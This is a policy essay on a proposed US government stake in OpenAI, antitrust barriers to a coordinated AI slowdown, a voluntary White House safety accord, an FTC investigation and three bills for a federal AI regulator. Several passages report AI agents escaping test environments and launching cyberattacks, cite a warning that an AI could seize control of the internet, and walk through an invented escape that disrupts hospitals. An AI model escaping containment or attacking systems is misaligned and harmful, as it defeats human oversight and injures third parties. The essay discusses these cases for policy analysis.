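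The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not say where the money would come from. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work that out together, so it was unclear how much each company would contribute, whether once or every year, and who would vote any shares. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered grants of up to $100,000 for research that built on them.

The paper also suggested higher capital gains taxes on the rich, taxes related to automated labour, and corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI would owe nothing under a tax on sustained returns until it made a profit.

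Altman had been much more specific in 2021. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value every year, in shares, to an American Equity Fund. The fund would also collect a 2.5% tax on private land, and it would pay every adult citizen in cash and shares. Under the share levy, a company's original owners would hold about 95% of it after two years and 78% after ten. The 5% gift that OpenAI discussed in 2026 therefore equals roughly two years of the levy.

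Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, noted that OpenAI published the paper while it faced growing competition and was preparing to list on the stock market. Futurism objected that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. This objection is strong against a fund that owns only AI developers but weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which would also include firms that use AI. Those firms could do well even if price cuts ruined the firms that sell it.

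### Altman, Sanders and Trump

Altman first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which broke the news of the talks in June 2026. The discussions centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns perhaps going to households as a dividend. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that Altman also visited Sanders and the leaders of both parties in Congress that week. Altman and Sanders both wanted a public fund that held AI shares, but people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5%, while Sanders wanted 50% with voting rights.

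On 5 June Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". He said that if people shared in AI's success, "they're gonna like it better". NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* reported that he planned to invite the large AI companies to the White House as soon as the following week. Steve Bannon, usually Trump's ally, sided with Sanders. He dismissed a small stake as "tip money" and wanted the government to force the companies to hand over half.

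Trump said he had spoken to all the companies, Fortune (2026) reported, but a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing giving the government equity. In a paper quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), Anthropic backed a related idea, "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people their own investments, with priority for those whose jobs are exposed to AI. These accounts would not require the government to own any part of Anthropic.

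The 5% figure became public on 2 July in a Financial Times report, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* summarises. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share of its equity into a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. The people who described the talks called them conceptual.

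A deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government got its stake in Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies, and no such law covers AI developers. Congress would also have to approve payments to citizens, because the Constitution lets the Treasury spend only what Congress has appropriated.

The talks appear to have produced no deal by early December 2026, and a deal had become harder to reach. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so its directors would have to justify to outside investors a gift worth tens of billions of dollars. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and some of them want far more than 5%. OpenAI was still private, though it had filed confidentially on 8 June for a listing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Tangermann's *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts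 Sputter and Stall* (2026) reported in November that it was falling short of its fundraising targets. New investors would pay less for shares in a company about to give away 5% of itself, unless they thought the government would then protect it.

### What 5% would pay each American

OpenAI's last completed funding round, in March 2026, valued it at $852 billion, and in November it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The table assumes that the fund pays out 5% of its value each year, the rate in Sanders's bill, to 340 million people.

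| | Total value | 5% stake | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at its March valuation | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| OpenAI at the valuation it sought in November | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, plus Anthropic at its first-day value | $3 trillion | $150 billion | $7.5 billion | $22 |

If OpenAI grew to ten times its March value, its shares would pay each person only about $63 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, a fund would need 5% stakes in companies worth $136 trillion, more than a hundred times the valuation OpenAI was seeking in November.

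If the $3.1 billion went only to a million people who had lost their jobs, each would receive a useful sum, about $3,100. Anthropic's idea of giving priority to exposed workers fits a small fund much better than OpenAI's promise to every citizen, though officials would have to decide who counted as exposed.

Until OpenAI made a profit, the fund would have to sell shares to raise cash, as would the fund under Sanders's bill. But a 5% stake would not give it control of the company, so it would not lose control by selling.

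### Intel and Alaska

Trump's model for a government stake is Intel. In August 2025 the administration took 9.9% of the company by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, into shares at $20.47 each. The stake cost $8.9 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and must vote with Intel's board on most matters.

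By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, which made the government's holding worth more than $40 billion, though chip shares in general had also risen sharply. The public has received no payments from the holding. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the gain will remain unrealised until the government sells.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the administration often took shares in other companies in exchange for federal money that was meant to come with no ownership attached. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the government held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June. Intel got cash for its shares, but OpenAI would get none, so its investors have wondered what else it expected in return.

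By contrast, Alaska's Permanent Fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. It owns a small stake in each of many companies, so it rarely decides the outcome of shareholder votes. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required at least a quarter of its mineral royalties to go into the fund. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982, which was $1,000 in 2025.

Alaska can pay that much because its fund holds more than $80 billion for fewer than 750,000 people, or over $100,000 each. OpenAI's $42.6 billion would come to $125 per American. Alaska's fund also receives new oil money every year, while OpenAI's gift would come once unless Congress turned it into a levy like the one Altman proposed in 2021.

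Alaska's politicians cannot spend the fund's principal without amending the state constitution, but Congress could empty a federal fund with an ordinary vote. Even in Alaska, politicians now fight every year over the size of the dividend, because the legislature decides how much of the fund's earnings to pay out.

### Regulating, buying from and rescuing the same company

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government with shares might become "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" that lowered the shares' value. For example, officials might test a new OpenAI model, find it dangerously good at attacking power grids and delay it for three months. If investors responded by cutting OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation by a tenth, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $6.25 billion, twice its yearly payout, and every citizen's holding would shrink.

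A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to prefer OpenAI over Anthropic. The government already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, because it takes 21% of their profits in tax, and it still bans profitable products. But the tax applies to every company, so the Treasury has little reason to care which one wins.

A government stake in OpenAI would give officials little financial reason to favor the company in purchasing. If the Pentagon moved a $1 billion contract from Anthropic to OpenAI and OpenAI kept 20% as profit, a 5% shareholder's portion would be $10 million, too little to sway a sensible official's choice of military supplier. The greater danger is a president who has promised voters a share in AI and does not want its value to fall before an election.

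Altman's plan for every developer to contribute shares would reduce favouritism among them. It would also make the government a part-owner of most of the industry, giving it a reason to oppose anything that hurts all the contributors at once, such as a price war or free open-weight models. A new company that had contributed no shares would compete against the government's own investments. Federal officials would have another reason to override state AI laws. States could still act on their own, and in July a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI.

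Altman discussed the stake with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, among others, while Lutnick was also involved in controlling the release of AI models. Lutnick had signed the letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, and he reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. The Financial Times report came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. There is no evidence that the offer helped OpenAI get approval, and Altman had begun pitching the idea more than a year before the delay. But a company should not negotiate a gift with an official whose permission it may need.

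The government already faces this conflict in chip exports. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The licences are meant to keep dangerous technology from China, but under this deal the government earns more each time it grants one.

Critics also fear a government bailout, which The Decoder thought a stake would make more likely if OpenAI's finances went wrong. Lichtenberg called a government stake in companies losing so much money "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI's internal documents had projected a loss of $14 billion for all of 2026, and its operating loss in the third quarter alone was almost that large. However, Lichtenberg's description fits a government that buys shares. Under the version reported in July, the companies would donate the shares at no cost to taxpayers, according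 to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

Spending $50 billion to save a stake worth $40 billion would make no financial sense. Governments rescue companies for other reasons, such as jobs, the risk to banks or the army's dependence on a supplier, and those reasons would exist without the stake. The stake would mainly make a rescue easier to defend, because a president could describe the rescue as protecting the public's investment.

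### An independent fund with non-voting shares

Supporters can answer much of this by putting non-voting shares in an independent fund. Such shares are common, and Amazon and Google already hold their Anthropic stakes in that form. Officials could not then use the stake to pick directors or change what a chatbot tells people about politics. But the shares would still lose value when a regulator delayed a model, so removing the votes does little about Purser's worry.

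Making the fund independent would help more if its managers had no say over AI rules and regulators were not responsible for its returns. But the president controls the Commerce Department and, since the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, could probably dismiss the fund's managers too. Altman has also proposed an American-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios thought this might let the government invest while playing a smaller role in regulation. However, the forum would take years to gain the kind of authority that Commerce was able to use in one evening.

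A better safeguard would be a law requiring the fund to sell a fifth of the donated shares every year and invest the proceeds in a broad mix of companies. After five years, the fund would have no special interest in OpenAI. OpenAI's own paper called for diversified investments, so the company would have little basis for objecting. The public would give up some of the gains if OpenAI did extremely well in exchange for smaller losses if it failed.

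The shares could also go directly into people's accounts. Axios mentioned Trump accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. No fund manager would then hold the shares on the government's behalf, but millions of small shareholders might still press politicians to treat the company leniently.

### Why a company might want the state as a shareholder

Casar's 3% tax would cost OpenAI about $1.2 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of revenue. A gift of 5% of its shares would use no cash, but its shareholders would bear the cost. Microsoft, which owns 27%, would bear about $11.5 billion of it at the March valuation.

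Giving the public 5% could also weaken support for costlier measures, because a company could argue that it has already paid its share when Congress debates a 50% stock tax or a tax on every token. Investors told Axios the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the two companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

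A government stake could help OpenAI's newer business. Landymore quotes a spokesman who named cybersecurity as a source of new sales. The federal government takes a close interest in who may use models with strong cyber abilities, and its agencies are likely customers for them. A competitor in which the government held no shares might reasonably suspect that it would wait longer for approval. David Sherman of io.net, which rents out computing power, warned that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval".

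Altman argued for giving citizens company shares in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when almost nobody was threatening to tax or nationalise OpenAI. That is evidence that he sincerely wants to share the wealth, but it does not explain why the federal government should hold the shares. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held about 26% of it after a reorganisation in October 2025. The foundation could probably put some of those shares into a trust for the public without waiting for Congress or involving any official who approves OpenAI's models.

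## The White House accord, the FTC investigation and the bills for an AI regulator

Even if the public owned part of OpenAI, somebody would still have to check that its models were safe. In the autumn of 2026, officials in Washington were divided over who should do this. President Trump trusted the companies to police themselves, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating them, and several members of Congress proposed a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

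Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments and launched cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models.

### The calls for a slowdown

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, cited the statement in support of a bill that would have the government track how much of AI development is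 automated.

Dario Amodei went further in September, when he said he wanted the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Otherwise, he warned, an AI system might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet in as little as six months.

Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from these calls. Sam Altman took a middle position, telling CNBC on 29 September that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

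Even if Amodei believes his warning, Anthropic has reason not to slow down alone. Its customers can leave at any time, and many would if OpenAI released a much better model while Anthropic waited. Anthropic would lose revenue, and the dangerous model would exist anyway. A company in this position may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. It needs some assurance that its rivals will slow down too, and the obvious way to get one is an agreement, but American law heavily restricts such agreements.

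### When a safety pause is a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between rivals to limit what they sell as one of the clearest violations. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each plan to release a new model in March but agree to wait until September. Their customers would spend six months with older models, and none of the three would have to cut prices in response to a rival's launch.

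The companies could also save money by pausing together. If Anthropic's research uses $6 billion of compute every six months, a joint pause that halved this would eventually save it $3 billion every six months, without the loss of customers it would suffer if it paused alone. The saving would come slowly because Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its compute whether it uses it or not. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such an agreement was an honest safety pause or a profitable cartel, and it could be both.

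Good motives would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a belief that competition itself is dangerous cannot justify restricting it. Signing the agreement in front of the president would not be enough either. Oil companies that had propped up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials knew about the scheme, but the Court held in 1940 that officials' approval gave no immunity when Congress had specified another way to obtain it.

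The companies have some legal options. Rivals may jointly ask the government for rules, as Pacing the Frontier did. Each may decide on its own to delay a model, as OpenAI did. They can probably also develop common safety tests, provided each company still decides when to release its models. They could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though its answer would not stop a customer from suing.

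AI companies that agreed to slow down would face much less legal risk if they had an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between rivals for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. That finding might be possible for a short pause before a dangerous release, but it would be harder to justify for a general slowdown lasting years.

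Congress does not appear to have granted an antitrust exemption for slowing AI down, and it is unclear whether any company has asked for one. The nearest measures concern security rather than agreements on when to release models. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 lets firms share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, and a House draft in June 2026 would have extended it to 2035, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In July, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, joined Republicans in introducing a bill that would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to his office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

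The government can avoid the problem by ordering each company to slow down. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, and the public can see who set the limit and challenge it.

### What the companies signed

Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX. The accord consisted of four voluntary steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). They include setting up "robust internal controls", hiring an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and creating a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The commitments also cover protection against AI systems gaining access they were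 not meant to have, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

None of the steps requires a company to slow down, so the accord did not do what Amodei had called for and did not need an antitrust exemption. Amodei said that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Earlier in the day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

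The arrangement closely resembles how large American companies have checked their accounts since the Enron scandal, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that deals with the auditor. But an accountant checks the books against detailed published standards, a public board inspects the accountants, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord sets no standard for a safe model, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its own procedures, however weak they were.

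Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). He planned to have about ten people oversee it, and he told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Mutual policing could be useful if a company is better than the government at spotting a rival's mistakes. It could also be risky under antitrust law, since a company would have to learn what its rivals were building and when they hoped to release it. An independent body that collected this information and published only its conclusions would be safer.

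Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted the wisdom of relying so heavily on self-policing when better models would make hacking incidents more serious. Some of the promises covered things the companies already did or had already promised, which made the accord easy to sign, although a public promise is a little harder to drop when a competitor gets ahead.

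The administration has since put some pressure on the companies. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline shows that officials expect compliance, but the accord has no penalty for missing it, so the companies' main reason to comply is that the government can hurt them in other ways, as Anthropic found in June.

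### What the FTC could do

On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents.

According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), the agency opened its investigation in the summer, before the OpenAI model went rogue, and expected to demand information within weeks. The investigation was therefore not a response to the accord. METR is a nonprofit that measures how capable AI models are and how dangerous they might be. The FTC's spokesperson declined to give details, so it is unclear whether the agency suspects METR of anything or mainly wants its records. The agency has limited power to sue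 genuine nonprofits for consumer harm, but it can demand documents from them. If an investigation made outside experts reluctant to examine AI companies, it would damage the checks that the accord depends on.

The FTC has not publicly named its legal basis. For consumer cases it normally relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the injury. When an escaped agent steals records from another company's website, the people in those records could hardly have avoided the harm, since they may never have used the agent. The FTC and the companies would probably argue more about whether weak testing was likely to cause such injuries, and the companies would point to the large benefits of their products.

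A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, which could give the accord some legal force. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, the FTC could bring a case. A promise of "robust" controls is too vague to help the FTC much in court.

The FTC can order companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Many of its cases end in a settlement that the company must obey for years. In 2012 Facebook accepted 20 years of outside privacy assessments, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 settlement. A similar settlement with OpenAI could turn a voluntary audit into a legal duty. But each settlement covers one company, usually long after the harm, and the FTC could not use one to require approval of every new model.

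The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling lets Trump dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will, so he could end the investigation or encourage the agency to pursue a company he dislikes. The FTC appears not to have brought a case by early December.

### The three bills

All three major bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and his colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws. In 2025, by contrast, Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws at all.

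Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the California Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Schiff's MONITOR Act followed on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released on 2 December. The table's entries for the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure and fines come from the July version, as described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

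| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | The developer's size, and any serious incident | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to use an advanced model, inside or outside the company |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, who must defend an emergency order at a hearing and then in court | The new regulator in Commerce | The commerce secretary |
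| What officials may block | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Any covered model without approval | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Who is liable | The developer, for up to $10 million per violation per day | Transformer's comparison mentions no new rule | The developer, for unintended harm its model does to others, as well as civil penalties |

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on information. Developers would have to assess their own risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident do not require anyone to have been harmed. But the bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor would check a company against its own plan, as under the accord.

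The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets a much higher threshold for blocking a model. The model must pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The commerce secretary could issue an order at once, but would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. Had the bill been law in June 2026, Howard Lutnick could not easily have used an unexplained export letter for the same purpose.

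The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a model go on sale unless officials stepped in. Hashim and his colleagues consider the MONITOR Act a full licensing system that would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If so, it would at least give companies a published process instead of a private request.

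The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models against government standards before developers used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much compute and other resources they put into development. Transformer reads the human oversight provision as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Because CAISI would impose the limits, companies could comply without forming a cartel, so this is the only one of the bills that would do what Amodei called for.

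### One escaped model under each plan

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A developer is testing an unreleased model on its own computers. The model escapes, breaks into a hospital group's network and disrupts it for a week. Nobody dies, and the damage comes to $40 million.

Under the accord, the developer's auditor and a board committee would look into what went wrong, but the accord names no one who could fine the company or compensate the hospitals. The FTC could investigate and perhaps reach a settlement a year or two later.

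Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably have to report the escape within 72 hours. Commerce could not block the model on the basis of the $40 million in damage, which is far below the threshold. It would need evidence that the next incident might be catastrophic, which may be true of a model that has just escaped.

The MONITOR Act's approval rule would not have helped before the escape, because the developer had not tried to release the model. The regulator could, however, use the incident to justify refusing approval later. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators should have tested the model before the developer used it internally, and might have found the weakness. If they missed it, the hospitals could claim their $40 million from the developer, apparently without proving that the developer had been careless.

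This example favours the SAFE AI Act because it concerns an internal escape. The bill might do much worse if the evaluators are slow or the standards are wrong. A developer with a useful and harmless medical model could wait months for a test designed for a different kind of system.

### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they govern. One version of the argument is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If audits, reports and the staff to handle them cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue, based on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. It would be 4% for a developer with annual sales of $500 million and 40% for one with $50 million.

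A size threshold largely removes this problem, because a start-up would have to become large before the rules cost it much. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The July bill kept different tiers for developers of different sizes, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the bill focused only on the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

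Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. Safe Superintelligence, a research company that set out to build superintelligent AI without selling products along the way, was worth $32 billion. A revenue threshold alone would miss such a company. The better design exempts small developers from routine paperwork but lets the government block a dangerous model, whoever made it.

Approval delays could protect the leading companies more than paperwork does. If approval under the MONITOR Act took three months, OpenAI would keep selling its existing models, while a newcomer with one model and costs of $100 million a month would spend $300 million before its first sale. The bill would need a firm deadline for decisions, and perhaps automatic approval of models that are clearly weaker than those already on sale.

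Liability has a similar effect. A new company with $100 million in the bank cannot pay a $1 billion claim, so the threat deters it less than it deters Google. Requiring insurance would fix that, but the premium might keep the newcomer out. I expect lawmakers to accept losing some newcomers, because a start-up's escaped model does as much damage as a large company's.

The secret August framework gives critics of regulatory capture better evidence than any of the bills do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government agreed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, and that smaller developers were unhappy that it stayed private. Newcomers cannot comply with rules they have not seen. Published rules with a size threshold would treat them much better than the current informal system.

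Companies could also capture regulation through their auditors, whom they usually choose and pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave many bad securities top ratings. The FRONTIER Act would require congressional auditors to report every year on whether the AI audit industry remains independent. Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, do not depend on the companies for business, though some may hope to work for them later.

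### What the companies lobby for

If licensing mainly protected the leading companies, they should be asking for it. Altman did suggest a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but since then the companies have mostly asked for a single federal law that imposes light requirements and replaces the states' laws.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed turning existing state requirements into federal law and barring states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the proposal's most important requirements, including severe-risk tests and outside audits, depended on methods that did not yet exist. States would therefore lose the power to add requirements before anybody knew how to apply those federal rules. In December Altman and Brockman publicly called for standards to keep people "in control of the future".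 Brockman is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the committee that campaigned against Alex Bores.

Anthropic's record is more surprising, because the company has long presented itself as the industry's advocate of strict rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its threshold for blocking a model was similar to the FRONTIER Act's. But according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the opinion of Commerce or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the possible harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it on sale.

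The draft would also have let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set safety standards, and it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. If the technology changed, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

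An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it set out proposals the company had promoted openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and escaped models.

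Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, since officials had shut down its models without explanation in June and a court had found that other officials punished it for its criticism. But if officials had to win in court before acting, a dangerous model could stay on sale while the case was heard. The July FRONTIER Act gives a developer a hearing after the order, which protects the developer from a baseless order and still lets officials respond quickly.

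The lobbying suggests that regulatory capture is a real danger, but more from a weak national law than from strict licensing. Under such a law, the companies could say that Washington regulated them, while the states lost the power to do more. The advocacy group ARI (2026) warned the Senate about this in a September letter signed by Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, among others. The signatories wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory standards, and asked Congress to leave states free to go further. All three December bills would leave states that freedom, but only the SAFE AI Act clearly meets the demand for mandatory standards set by the government.

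Company support does not prove that a rule is bad. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the companies' calls for regulation and took up the suggestion of placing independent monitors inside them. Whether a bill is good depends on its terms, such as who picks the auditors, who can act in an emergency and whether the rules can change.

### Congress, the courts and Britain

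House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto a strong bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each. This makes Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act valuable. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she stressed that the act would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

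The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government testing might begin in September 2028, a year after the end of the period that Amodei warned about. CAISI needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could start with the duties that need no new tests, such as reporting incidents, and add the others as CAISI becomes ready.

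Public Citizen and other nonprofits have gone to court instead. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law on unfair business practices, seeking to halt the development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. A judge may be reluctant to order an industry-wide halt under a general consumer law, even though the nonprofits can quote the companies' own leaders on the technology's dangers.

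On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.
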